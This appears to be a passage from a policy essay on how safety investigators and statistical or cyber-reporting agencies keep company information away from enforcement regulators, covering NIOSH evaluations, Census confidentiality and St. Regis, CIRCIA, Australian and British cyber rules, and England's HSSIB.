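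NIOSH may send officers to the factory if it decides it has reasonable cause to investigate. If it decides otherwise, it explains its decision in writing. The officers usually tell the employer in advance, but can arrive unannounced if a warning would spoil the investigation. They show their credentials, explain the purpose of the visit and name the records they want. The employer should identify any trade secrets at this point and can later check the officers' photographs for them. Representatives of the employer and the workers may join the first inspection to point out the suspected hazard.

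The officers can then sample the air and materials, inspect machines and copy relevant records. They may question managers and employees in private, and the employer must provide a room for interviews if one is reasonably available. Employees can choose whether to wear sampling devices or have medical examinations. NIOSH pays for the examinations, and a blood sample can reveal an exposure that the company never measured.

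At the end of an evaluation, NIOSH issues a determination that lists the substance, the levels found and whether they are potentially harmful. It sends copies to the employer and the workers' representatives. The employer must post it near the affected workplace for 30 days or give NIOSH the employees' addresses so that the agency can write to them directly. NIOSH also publishes reports of on-site evaluations online without naming companies or employees.

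The employer is free to ignore the recommendations. An undated NIOSH booklet says that many employers try to correct the problems, but it gives no figure. The employer must post the findings, so workers exposed to the solvent can at least learn about the problem even if the employer does nothing.

### When the employer refuses

If the employer turns the officers away, NIOSH has to ask a federal judge for an order. Neither section 669 nor the regulations let it fine the employer for refusing. The kind of order it needs depends on what it wants to see. In *Matter of Inland Steel Co* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, 1980), for example, NIOSH had applied for a warrant to inspect parts of a steelworks in East Chicago after employees expressed concern about breathing problems, high blood pressure and exposure to a cleaning solvent.

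The judge let NIOSH enter, take samples, interview employees privately and examine those who agreed. NIOSH only had to give him enough detail about the employees' requests to decide independently whether an inspection was justified. It did not have to show that the company had probably broken a safety rule. This standard suits a research body, which often investigates because nobody yet knows whether a substance is dangerous.

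The judge refused to include medical and personnel records in the warrant. NIOSH would have to subpoena them, which would let the company challenge the demand before handing anything over, whereas an employer who receives a warrant must comply immediately or risk contempt proceedings. The judge accepted that inspectors might need to arrive unannounced, since a company could clean up a workshop beforehand. But he did not think it reasonable to presume that companies would falsify or destroy their records while they contested a subpoena. The physical inspection was also delayed, because NIOSH applied for the warrant in March 1980 and did not receive it until June.

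### The Westinghouse medical records

A longer dispute led to *United States of America v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1980), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. In February 1978 a union officer asked NIOSH to investigate a Westinghouse plant in Trafford, Pennsylvania, that made electrical insulators. He suspected that the chemical methyl ethyl ketone was causing allergic reactions. NIOSH's experts visited in April and ruled it out as a hazard, but suspected another chemical, hexahydrophthalic anhydride (HHPA), which the request had not mentioned.

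NIOSH tested 28 employees who worked with HHPA and found antibodies to it in 12. Some also had less lung capacity than their age, height, sex and race would predict. The doctor in charge wanted to know whether these signs had appeared before or after the employees began working with the chemical. Westinghouse had records of their hiring examinations and later check-ups, so he asked for the full medical files of everyone who worked in that area or had moved from it to another part of the plant.

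Westinghouse refused, and then refused to obey the subpoena that followed. It offered to supply the files if the employees gave written consent and the government promised in writing not to disclose the contents to third parties. The government would not accept the second condition. NIOSH sued and won in the district court, and Westinghouse appealed.

The appeals court first found that NIOSH met the ordinary test for a government subpoena, which requires authority to investigate, a clear enough demand and reasonably relevant documents. The judges also rejected the company's proposal to hand over only excerpts about allergies, blood tests and breathing tests, because a cough that looked trivial in one file might matter if it appeared in many others.

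The court then considered the employees' constitutional right to privacy, which it weighed against the public need for the files. It listed seven factors:

- the type of record
- the information it does or might contain
- the harm that later disclosure without consent could cause
- the damage to the relationship in which the record arose, such as that between an employee and a company doctor
- the safeguards against unauthorised disclosure
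- the agency's need for access
- any statute, public policy or other public interest in favour of access

NIOSH won again on these facts. Congress had given the agency a duty to investigate, it needed the earlier results for comparison, and most of the files probably contained routine tests. NIOSH kept its extracts in locked cabinets and published only combined data. The court found no evidence that these precautions were inadequate.

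But some employees might have told the company doctor about private matters unrelated to their work. The court therefore sent the case back to the district court and required NIOSH to notify the employees before it examined their files. Employees could object in writing to the disclosure of particular material, and NIOSH could treat silence as consent. If NIOSH still wanted material an employee had asked to protect, the district court would weigh the interests again. The judges decided against requiring written consent from everyone, partly because some employees might refuse simply to please their employer.

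The ruling came more than two years after the union's request. The dispute delayed the comparison with earlier records, but NIOSH had already sent its preliminary findings to the company and the workers in March 1979, which it could do because it had tested the employees itself. The case protected the employees' privacy rather than the company's interests, and the judgment did not stop OSHA from using NIOSH's conclusions about the plant.

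### What NIOSH sends to OSHA

The regulations require NIOSH to inform the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, at several points. States that run their own workplace safety programmes receive some of the same information.

| What NIOSH finds | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable basis for alleging an imminent danger | A warning to the Department of Labor or the state agency | During or after the investigation; it must warn the employer and endangered workers immediately |
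| Any final determination, whether or not it identifies a hazard | A copy to the Department of Labor and the state agency | After the investigation |
| A substance that is potentially toxic at the levels found and has no safety standard | The determination and the supporting criteria to the Secretary of Labor | Immediately |

For mines, the copies go to MSHA. Neither section 669 nor the health hazard regulations contains a limited-use rule. NIOSH cannot impose penalties itself, but nothing in those provisions prevents an enforcement agency from opening a case because of what NIOSH found.

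An employer that asks NIOSH for help can therefore end up giving OSHA a reason to visit. NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation (HHE) Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a shipbuilding company whose managers were worried about metals and noise. NIOSH found that some employees' noise exposure exceeded OSHA's permissible limit. This does not by itself prove a violation, since the law may also take account of the protection the employer provided, but OSHA could use the finding to decide where to inspect. The online report leaves out the company's name, but this makes little difference because the regulations require NIOSH to send a copy to the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, and do not require it to remove the name.

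In the inequality from the first section, *q* is close to 1 for anything that ends up in a determination. Some employers still request evaluations, probably because the benefit is large and the likely penalty is often small. NIOSH provides doctors and industrial hygienists free of charge, and many of the hazards they study have no specific legal limit. At a paper mill whose managers asked for help with a fungal disease, NIOSH found that 162 of 645 workers met its case definition. The managers needed to know how people were catching the disease, and the investigation was more likely to help them than to expose a breach of a numerical limit. An employer who doesn't request an evaluation also cannot stop the workers from requesting one.

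It is hard to tell how many employers avoid the NIOSH programme because of OSHA. NIOSH received only 152 requests in 2025, but many employers may never have heard of the programme.

NIOSH's confidentiality rules mainly protect workers from their employer. Employers get some protection for trade secrets, but much less for evidence of their own failings.

OSHA staff can also request a NIOSH evaluation themselves or encourage an employer or a union to do so, according to NIOSH's guide for them, *Health Hazard Evaluation Program* (2012). If OSHA already has a case against an employer, the guide advises waiting until it closes, which helps keep NIOSH's scientists from acting as OSHA's investigators. But the guide also suggests that OSHA could make a request for an evaluation part of a settlement. An employer in that position might reasonably see the two agencies as working together.

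Sharing information does not guarantee action, either. When NIOSH reports a toxic substance that no standard covers, section 669 sets no deadline for the Secretary of Labor to respond. The Secretary of Transportation, by contrast, has 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation. OSHA can leave a NIOSH warning unanswered, much as the officials responsible for Centralia did with their inspectors' reports.

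### The programme after the 2025 staff cuts

The evaluation programme is small, with about 40 staff in 2012. By early 2026 it had responded to more than 16,000 requests, according to NIOSH's *eNews* (2026). Most requests do not lead to a visit. In 2025 NIOSH made 14 site visits and emergency deployments, published 18 final reports and sent 51 informational letters.

In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off close to 900 of NIOSH's 1,000 employees, according to The Independent's *Hundreds of laid-off researchers at US workplace safety center are being reinstated*. Cleanfax's *US Reverses Job Cuts at National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the government brought back 328 of them in May. The government cancelled the remaining layoffs in January 2026. WHIO's *Administration reinstates hundreds of health and safety officials who were laid off* reported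 that the reversal covered everyone except those who had left voluntarily.

The number of visits had already been falling. NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation (HHE) Program 2023 Annual Report* lists 38 site visits and deployments, and the *Health Hazard Evaluation (HHE) Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 29. The drop to 14 in 2025 was much steeper, although requests fell only from 165 to 152. The layoffs are the obvious explanation, but NIOSH has not given a reason, and emergencies such as the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii can raise a year's total.

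Reports take a long time to produce, so the cuts that reduced visits in 2025 may not affect the number of final reports until 2026 or later. That number rose from 15 to 18 in 2025, but the five reports that NIOSH featured in its 2025 annual report all have case numbers from 2023 or 2024.

The layoffs left NIOSH's right of entry and its duty to answer requests unchanged. Everett Kelley, president of the union that represents NIOSH employees, called the cuts illegal because the law requires much of the institute's work. Section 669 does require NIOSH to make a determination when someone submits a proper request, but it does not specify how many investigators the government must employ. An evaluation body can therefore keep all its legal powers and lose most of its ability to use them.

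Not all staff returned after reinstatement. Union stewards at NIOSH's Spokane laboratory, which is separate from the evaluation programme, estimated that one division there had lost about a quarter of its staff and another about half, according to The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back* (2026). ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (October 2026) reported that NIOSH's parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was still slow to hire. The evaluation programme still accepts requests, and its recent cases include nitroglycerin at an explosives manufacturer and lead at an ammunition factory.

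## Official statistics and cyber incident reports: information regulators may not use

While NIOSH sends its determinations to the department that can fine the employer, the US Census Bureau must keep the information it collects from companies away from regulators. It can require companies to report their sales, costs and payrolls, but the law lets it use the answers only to produce statistics. Newer laws apply the same idea to cyberattacks to encourage victims to report them.

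### A promise to manufacturers

The Census Bureau has a right of access to company information, and Title 13 of the U.S. Code sets fines for companies that refuse to answer. Section 9, reproduced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*, bars officials from using a company's answers for anything except statistics, publishing figures that would identify the company, or letting anyone but sworn staff see its return.

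The rule grew out of a dispute within one department. In 1903 Congress moved the Census Bureau into the new Department of Commerce and Labor, which also housed the Bureau of Corporations, an agency that investigated big business. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, recount that the department's secretary told the census director to give the Bureau of Corporations access to manufacturers' returns. The director refused because he had collected them under a pledge of secrecy, and the cabinet sided with him. The story comes from the statistician Walter Willcox, who warned that his memory might be wrong. Congress did write the pledge into the law for the 1910 census, but only for businesses.

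Other people had to rely on a proclamation by President Taft, which promised that nobody would be harmed by answering. During the First World War, officials used individual census answers to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, arguing that a proclamation did not have the force of law. Congress extended the statutory protection to individuals in 1929.

### St. Regis and the copies in the filing cabinet

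In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, asked the Census Bureau for the returns of companies it was investigating. Ed Goldfield, a Bureau official, refused. He later recalled telling the FTC's staff that they could copy a blank census form, put their own name on it and make the companies fill it in.

The FTC's staff replied that companies would answer the FTC less honestly. They wanted to use the returns as evidence in court because companies had completed them in the belief that it was safe to tell the truth, relying on the promise that the FTC was trying to get around.

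The Bureau sent each company a spare form marked "Keep this copy for your files", so that both sides could refer to it if a question came up. The FTC began demanding these copies from the companies.

One of the companies was St. Regis Paper, which had been buying other firms. The FTC first asked it for information in September 1956, and opened a formal investigation in January 1959 after long arguments with the company's lawyer. It then ordered St. Regis to file special reports, including copies of its census returns. St. Regis left many of the questions unanswered, and in September 1959 the government sued for a court order and a statutory penalty of $100 for each day of delay.

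The government was divided when the case reached the Supreme Court. The Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of the Budget believed that the law protected the copies, but the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers disagreed. The census form carried a promise that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation".

In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the FTC. Justice Tom Clark's majority opinion held that section 9 restricted only the officials who received the information. It did not cover papers in the company's own files, and neither a presidential proclamation nor a sentence printed on a form could extend it. Clark pointed out that Congress had used broader language when it wanted to protect a document wherever it was, as when it kept certain railway and road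 accident reports out of damages suits.

Clark also reasoned that the FTC could have ordered St. Regis to supply the same facts in a new report, so the copy merely saved work. That is hard to reconcile with the FTC staff's statement to Goldfield that they wanted the copies because they expected a new report to be less honest.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He observed that the Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, so a promise that it would not use the returns for those purposes would be empty unless it also bound the agencies that do. His reading of the promise seems better than Clark's, although Clark may still have been right about the statute.

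The Court also upheld the daily penalty. It had run from July 1959 until the Court suspended it in February 1961, for a total of about $57,000 across all the unanswered questions.

The dispute was already hurting the census. In June 1961 the Bureau's director, Richard Scammon, told the Justice Department that some of the largest companies had stopped reporting for a few basic series, and that others had become more reluctant to volunteer data. He had a reason to stress the damage, since he wanted the antitrust lawyers to back off. But a statistical series can lose much of its value if even one dominant company stops reporting.

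Scammon also had a practical worry that companies' legal departments would check each return for what it might reveal under other laws. The Bureau wanted quick answers, often before a company had audited its accounts.

At congressional hearings in 1962, Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, argued that the Court had not gone far enough and that antitrust enforcers should see the original returns as well. He complained that confidentiality turned law enforcement into "blind man's buff" between departments of one government. Congress sided with the statisticians and, in October 1962, added a clause to section 9 that remains in the U.S. Code. The clause bars agencies from demanding a company's retained copy except for census work. It also makes the copies immune from legal process, and nobody may use one as evidence without the company's consent.

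The clause protects only the document, so regulators can still discover the facts in it by other means. For example, the FTC can send a company its own questions, which the company has to answer from its ledgers.

### The general rule for federal statistics

Section 9 applies to the Census Bureau. The U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002) covers all federal agencies that collect information for exclusively statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. The uses it forbids include any administrative, regulatory or law enforcement purpose that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of an identifiable respondent.

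The current version is section 3572 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, part of the *Confidential Information Protection* provisions. An agency may disclose identifiable information for another purpose only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. An official who willfully discloses the information to someone not entitled to it, knowing that the law prohibits this, commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000 or both.

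The criminal penalty gives junior officials a good reason to refuse if a superior wants to share information with an enforcement agency as a favour. It also helps companies estimate *q*, the chance that their information reaches an enforcer, because they know that anyone who leaks it could go to prison.

A narrow exception in the U.S. Code lets an agency give protected information to law enforcement to prosecute a person who supplied false statistics. This should do little harm to candour, because honest companies can be confident that the exception will never apply to them.

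Before collecting information, statistical agencies must also tell the public if they might use it for anything other than statistics. This makes it harder for them to collect data for one stated purpose and later use it for another.

A strict rule hardly hinders statisticians because they seldom need to name anyone. The Census Bureau can publish the paper industry's output without naming St. Regis. But a body that finds a dangerous fault in one company's product has to identify the product to get people to stop using it.

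### Two routes for an American cyber incident

A company that suffers a cyberattack is the victim of a crime, but its own poor security may have let the attackers in. The government wants to hear about the attack quickly so that it can warn others, but the company may worry that a regulator will see its report.

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA mainly advises companies and circulates warnings, and it has no general power to fine them for weak security.

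If criminals break into a power company's computers and demand a ransom, the company must report the incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA reviews the report at once and sends out technical warnings that don't name the company.

The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* section bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company, or taking enforcement action against it, on the basis of information obtained solely through its report to CISA. Courts and regulators may not receive the report in evidence, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand it. The same applies to drafts and other records the company created only to make the report. The public cannot get the report through a freedom-of-information request either.

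There are several exceptions:

- Federal agencies may use the report to investigate or prosecute a crime arising out of the incident. The obvious targets are the attackers, but the wording does not exclude crimes by the company.
- The ban on regulatory use does not apply where a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA.
- Officials may draw on reports when they write cybersecurity regulations. A company's report might therefore lead to stricter rules for its whole industry, including itself.

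The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes an exemption that spares companies from reporting twice if they report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. But the ban on regulatory use covers information reported directly to CISA, so a company that reported only to its regulator would apparently lose that protection.

If the power company keeps quiet and CISA hears about the attack from somebody else, the second route begins. It has four steps:

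1. CISA asks the company for information. An answer at this point gets the same protection as a report, according to the U.S. Code.
2. If the company has not given an adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena.
3. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue. A judge can then punish continued refusal as contempt of court.
4. If the company complies with the subpoena, CISA examines what it has handed over. Where the facts may justify regulatory action or a prosecution, CISA can pass them to the regulator or the Attorney General, who may use them against the company.

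The company therefore loses its protection if it holds out until the subpoena. This works somewhat like a penalty for refusing, but its severity depends on what the company was hiding. A company that ignored CISA but had excellent security has little to fear from a referral, while one that had left a known vulnerability unfixed for a year could face a large fine from its regulator.

The first step also weakens companies' incentive to report on time. A company can stay silent, wait to see whether CISA finds out, and still keep its protection if it then answers the request. CIRCIA sets no fine for a late report. Congress seems to have cared more about getting the information eventually than about punishing delay, but a warning three weeks late may be useless to the next victim.

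Nobody can yet say how companies will respond, because the reporting duty is not in force. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and has since missed several dates for finishing it. The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

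CISA will have to publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues. The figures should give outsiders some idea of how often companies withhold information.

### Australia's limited-use rule

Australia's parliament passed two laws protecting cyber incident information in November 2024. The Cyber Security Act 2024 protects what companies tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major incidents. It also protects the ransom payment reports that larger businesses must file within 72 hours. A companion Act amended the Intelligence Services Act 2001 to protect information that companies volunteer to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency.

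ASD can share the information for listed purposes, such as dealing with the incident or protecting critical infrastructure. Agencies that receive it may not use it to investigate or punish a breach of the law by the company that supplied it. Its use as evidence against that company is also limited.

The main exception to the ban on investigative use is for criminal offences, so the ban chiefly protects a company against civil penalties and regulatory action. A company that has been careless with customers' data is usually more likely to face these than prosecution.

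The rule, which one proposal would extend to AI incidents, leaves regulators free to collect the same facts themselves. If a hospital group tells ASD that attackers stole patient records, the privacy regulator cannot build a case on what the group told ASD. But it can use its own powers to demand the group's security logs, and the group cannot refuse on the ground that ASD already has them. The Australian government has said explicitly that the rule is not a safe harbour.

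This is probably the right place to draw the line. If telling ASD about a fact stopped a regulator from obtaining or using it, a company would have a strong incentive to shield its worst failings from the regulator by reporting them to ASD early and in detail.

### Britain's memorandum

Britain has tried to get a similar result without a statute. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations under cyber attack. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can fine organisations heavily for poor security. In September 2023 the heads of the two bodies signed a memorandum of understanding.

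Under the memorandum, the NCSC will not pass on information that an organisation gives it in confidence about an incident unless the organisation consents. The ICO agreed to encourage victims to work with the NCSC and to take this cooperation into account when it sets fines. Victims must still report many personal data breaches directly to the ICO, generally within 72 hours.

In the earlier inequality, the consent rule lowers *q* and the promise of a smaller fine lowers *F*. The FAA similarly combined secrecy with leniency for pilots who report to NASA. The offer to British companies is less definite than the one to pilots, because the ICO decides in each case how much to reduce the fine for cooperation.

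The memorandum was quick to make because it did not need a vote in Parliament. For the same reason, a company cannot enforce it in court and has to trust the two public bodies to keep their agreement with each other.

### Three leaks

Information can get past each of these firewalls in three ways. A regulator may find a copy in the company's own files, it may use the protected information as a lead to other evidence, or lawmakers may change the rule after the company has disclosed the information.

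| Rule | Copies held by the firm | Leads from protected material | Later changes in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census returns | Closed since 1962 | Mostly closed, because regulators never see a return | Open, as the Second World War showed |
| Other federal statistics | No express protection in section 3572 | Mostly closed, for the same reason | Open |
| Reports to CISA | Closed for the report and its drafts, open for other records | Partly open | Open |
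| Australia | Open to a regulator's own powers | Closed on paper for civil matters, hard to police | Open |
| British memorandum | Open to a regulator's own powers | Mostly closed unless the victim consents | Open, and no legislation is needed |

**Copies held by the firm.** The census clause and CIRCIA both expressly protect a company's own copy of what it reported to the government, but section 3572 restricts only agencies and their staff, much as section 9 did before 1962. A regulator could therefore use the reasoning in *St. Regis* to ask a company for its copy of its response to another statistical survey.

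CIRCIA does not protect the evidence behind the report. The company's network logs exist independently of the report, so a regulator or a customer who sues can still demand them. The proposed rule would even preserve such evidence for them by requiring companies to keep their records of an incident for two years (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). A company might otherwise have deleted many of these records in the ordinary course of business.

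A regulator's use of leads from protected material is harder to prevent because it may leave no trace. Suppose CISA shares the power company's report with the energy regulator so that the regulator can help contain the attack. An official there reads that the attackers used an old password. Some months later, the regulator inspects the company and asks about old passwords. Once the company answers, the regulator can argue that it did not obtain the fact "solely" through the report.

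CIRCIA bans using the report to regulate, and choosing whom to inspect is arguably part of regulating. But unlike the FAA's rule on NASA reports, the statute does not mention derived evidence. It also does not require the regulator to prove where it got the idea for an inspection. American criminal law is stricter. Since *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity have had to show that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of that testimony.

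The Australian rule is better drafted on this point, since it forbids using the information to assist an investigation as well as to bring a case. The company would still have to find out that the regulator had used its information this way. Keeping the information from the regulator's staff is more reliable than telling them not to use it, which is why the census and the British memorandum offer better protection here. But a regulator who never sees the report cannot help with the emergency.

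**Later changes in the law.** A legislature can always withdraw a promise, and the US Congress has done so in wartime. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the Commerce Department give census information to any federal agency that wanted it for the conduct of the war. It covered records "now or hereafter in the possession" of the department, including answers people had already given under the promise. Anderson and Seltzer found evidence of at least 31 requests within 96 days of the president issuing the regulations. Businesses seem to have accepted these disclosures, which mostly served war planning and procurement. The provision lapsed in 1947.

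A promise of confidentiality can also fail without any new law. Companies voluntarily gave the US Bureau of Mines statistics on oil. The Bureau's form asked each company whether its data could be disclosed. If a company ticked "no", the Bureau promised to keep the data confidential from everyone except defence agencies. In February 1957, after petrol prices jumped during the Suez crisis, the Attorney General asked for the Bureau's petroleum files for an antitrust investigation.

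The Bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, objected that companies would stop reporting. The Interior Department backed him at first, but in September it let the Justice Department's staff see the files. The budget officials who supervised federal statistics concluded that they could not stop it. They had thought that a 1942 law on sharing information between agencies gave them the power to decide such cases, but it apparently gave that power to the agency holding the data. One official advised keeping the affair quiet, because the statistical system would suffer if companies heard about it.

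A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies in 1958, and a judge acquitted them in 1960 after hearing the prosecution's evidence. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the dispute over the Bureau's files played any part in the trial, so the government gained very little by breaking its word.

The British memorandum is open to the same kind of pressure. Ankeny wanted to keep his promise, but his superiors could overrule him because it rested on administrative practice. The census officials who refused the FTC in the same decade could rely on a statute. Even a statute may not protect data if another statute conflicts with it. In 1991 the Justice Department decided that the government's energy statisticians had to give company data to any federal agency that requested it for official use, including law enforcement.

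The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical signs of an attack, and the U.S. Code bars governments from using that information to regulate the companies' lawful activities. The Act expired after ten years, on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it in November only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Its sunset clause keeps the protections in force for information shared before the Act expires. Information shared in September 2025 therefore stayed protected in October, but companies had good reason to wait before sharing anything new that month.

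A clause of this kind helps against neglect, but a determined legislature could repeal it. The surest protection is not to have the information. NASA returns the strip with the pilot's name, so no later law can make it hand the name over. Australian statisticians of the 1890s were willing to destroy individual returns for the same reason. In the 1920s, when a congressman threatened to subpoena his records on car makers, the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, Ethelbert Stewart, reportedly told him he would burn them first. Few evaluation bodies can destroy their records, because they need them to check a company's later claims and to defend their own findings.

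## Health care in England: an investigator with protected evidence

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) studies why patients in England come to harm. It has to keep its evidence to support its findings, so Parliament made it a crime for its staff to disclose that evidence without authority. HSSIB is separate from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which registers and inspects hospitals and other care providers and can prosecute them for unsafe care. In 2025 a government review recommended moving HSSIB's work into CQC, and ministers pursued the idea for over a year before dropping it.

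NHS Providers' *Sections 109-135; Schedules 13, 14 and 15* explains that HSSIB's predecessor, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), worked inside an NHS body under ministerial directions. The government modelled HSIB on accident investigators in other industries. Part 4 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* replaced it with HSSIB, an independent statutory body that opened on 1 October 2023.

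### Powers to enter and question

Suppose several hospitals have given patients the wrong dose of a drug using the same model of infusion pump. HSSIB normally decides whether to investigate, although the Health Secretary can direct it to do so. Its investigators may enter the hospitals, or any other premises in England except private homes, and the Act does not require them to get a warrant. They may copy documents, inspect the pumps and take one away, unless removing it would put a patient at risk.

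An investigator can also send a written notice requiring anyone to answer questions or hand over information, documents or equipment. The notice must explain why the investigator thinks the person has something the investigation needs. The person may refuse if the answer might incriminate them, the material is legally privileged, or providing it would endanger a patient.

The exception for self-incrimination limits what HSSIB can compel people to disclose. A nurse who fears prosecution for setting the pump wrongly can lawfully stay silent. She may be the only person who knows what the screen showed, so HSSIB needs her to volunteer the information.

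Anyone who obstructs an investigator's entry or search, ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives false information commits an offence. The penalty is a fine, and the Act sets no maximum. Company directors can be personally liable if their neglect led to the offence. The fines for obstruction and for ignoring a notice are refusal penalties. In practice, HSSIB prefers to work by consent, according to its report *Self-harm risk of patients under continuous observation in hospital wards*.

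HSSIB cannot close a ward or fine a hospital for bad care. It publishes recommendations and sets a deadline for each recipient to reply in writing, saying what they propose to do. Private companies must reply too, which they do not have to do for NTSB recommendations. Failing to reply is not an offence under the Act. HSSIB may publish the responses it receives, so a recipient who does nothing risks embarrassment.

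### What counts as protected

The Act calls HSSIB's evidence "protected material". The term covers any information, document or object that HSSIB holds for its investigations and that relates to a patient safety incident, unless it is already lawfully public. The protection therefore covers interviews, emails, medical records and the pump. It applies even if HSSIB decides not to investigate the incident.

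HSSIB's staff may not disclose protected material to anyone outside the body, and the ban continues after they leave. The Act also stops other public bodies from using most of their legal powers to demand or seize the material from HSSIB. A hospital that receives protected material in a draft report commits an offence if it knowingly passes the material on without a reasonable excuse.

HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists four exceptions:

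- disclosures for the purposes of an investigation
- disclosures relating to the investigation or prosecution of offences
- disclosures needed to deal with a serious and continuing safety risk
- disclosures that the High Court orders

The exception for safety risks works as a narrow referral rule. If HSSIB learns that a hospital is still using the faulty pumps, it may warn someone who can stop their use. The rule is discretionary, so HSSIB does not have to report every breach of the safety rules it comes across.

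HSSIB can also publish protected material in a report if it decides that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of discouraging future witnesses. It may not name people who gave evidence or were involved in the incident without their consent. Unlike a statistical office, it can therefore identify a dangerous product without naming a nurse who was involved.

The Health Secretary can add exceptions by regulation, for example for a particular type of equipment, but not for a particular incident. A minister therefore cannot write a regulation just to open the files on one hospital scandal. A broader exception could still weaken the protection for everyone.

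The ban on disclosure covers what HSSIB holds, but not the hospital's own records. CQC can still demand the pump's maintenance log from the hospital, and the nurse's professional regulator can question her directly. As under Australia's cyber law, regulators have to collect their own evidence.

A separate rule bars the use of HSSIB's reports as evidence in proceedings to decide civil or criminal liability, in employment tribunals, or before professional regulators such as the General Medical Council. This rule is broader than the NTSB's, but CQC can still read a published HSSIB report and decide to inspect the hospital.

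A party to a case can ask the High Court to admit a final or interim report. The judge may do so only if the interests of justice outweigh the risk of deterring people from giving information to investigations and the risk of hindering improvements in patient safety. HSSIB may put its view to the court.

### Coroners and bereaved families

The bill the government introduced in 2021 included an exception that would have let coroners obtain protected material. Coroners investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths, and they can order witnesses and organisations to provide evidence. The case for the exception was that a coroner has a legal duty to find out how someone died, and might reach the wrong answer without evidence that another public body already has. Coroners also have their own safety role, since they can write to organisations about preventing further deaths.

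Opponents of the exception worried mainly that staff would say less to HSSIB if their accounts could reach an inquest, where families' lawyers and journalists might hear them. The House of Lords removed the exception, and the government accepted the change. Whitford (2022), in *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022*, thanked ministers for protecting the "safe space", the usual name for HSSIB's promise of confidentiality. She argued that health systems make errors or fail to prevent them, "so we need people to be candid".

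The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, also wanted access, and its *Briefing for Peers on the Health and Care Bill* supported an amendment to grant it. But HSSIB's list of exceptions includes neither the Ombudsman nor coroners. It would have been hard to give one access and refuse the other, because both investigate harm to patients and could say they needed the full facts.

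Coroners can still question the nurse and obtain the hospital's records. They can apparently also use a published HSSIB report, because the ban on using these reports as evidence does not mention inquests, and inquests do not decide civil or criminal liability. A coroner who wants the evidence behind a report has to apply to the High Court.

HSSIB may know something about a patient's death that it cannot tell the bereaved family. Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for harmed patients and their families, was among the critics of the safe space for this reason. A report about weaknesses in a national system can also leave a family without an explanation of what happened to their relative. HSSIB must publish procedures for involving patients and families so far as is reasonable and practicable, but this does not give them a right to see the evidence.

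The investigators reply that the nurse might never have given her account without the promise. Disclosure would help a family in its own case, but it would harm later patients if other staff stopped talking. This is a good argument for protecting interviews, but a weaker one for protecting a maintenance log that the hospital could have been ordered to produce. The family may be able to get the log from the hospital if the hospital has kept it and the family knows to ask.

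### A missed diagnosis

An aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. It can kill within hours and is easily mistaken for a heart attack or a less serious condition. HSIB, the predecessor body, examined the case of a fit 54-year-old man who went to hospital with chest pain after exercising. Staff did not recognise the tear at first, and he died.

HSIB published its report in January 2020. HSIB looked beyond the decisions of the staff involved and examined why emergency departments in general were missing aortic dissection, including how they assessed patients on arrival. It recommended that the Royal College of Emergency Medicine and the Royal College of Radiologists produce national guidance on detecting the condition. The two colleges published a joint guideline in November 2021.

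In its annual report for 2025–26, HSSIB said that better diagnosis of aortic dissection was helping more than 300 additional patients each year get life-saving treatment. The figure is HSSIB's own, and the colleges and hospitals did much of the work. But the case shows how an investigator without enforcement powers can be useful, because a regulator could not have fixed the problem by fining one hospital for one missed diagnosis.

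The investigation is poor evidence for the 2022 Act, however, because HSIB completed it more than three years before the new powers and the statutory ban on disclosure took effect. HSIB could offer staff some confidentiality, but it lacked the legal protection that HSSIB has today.

### The Dash review

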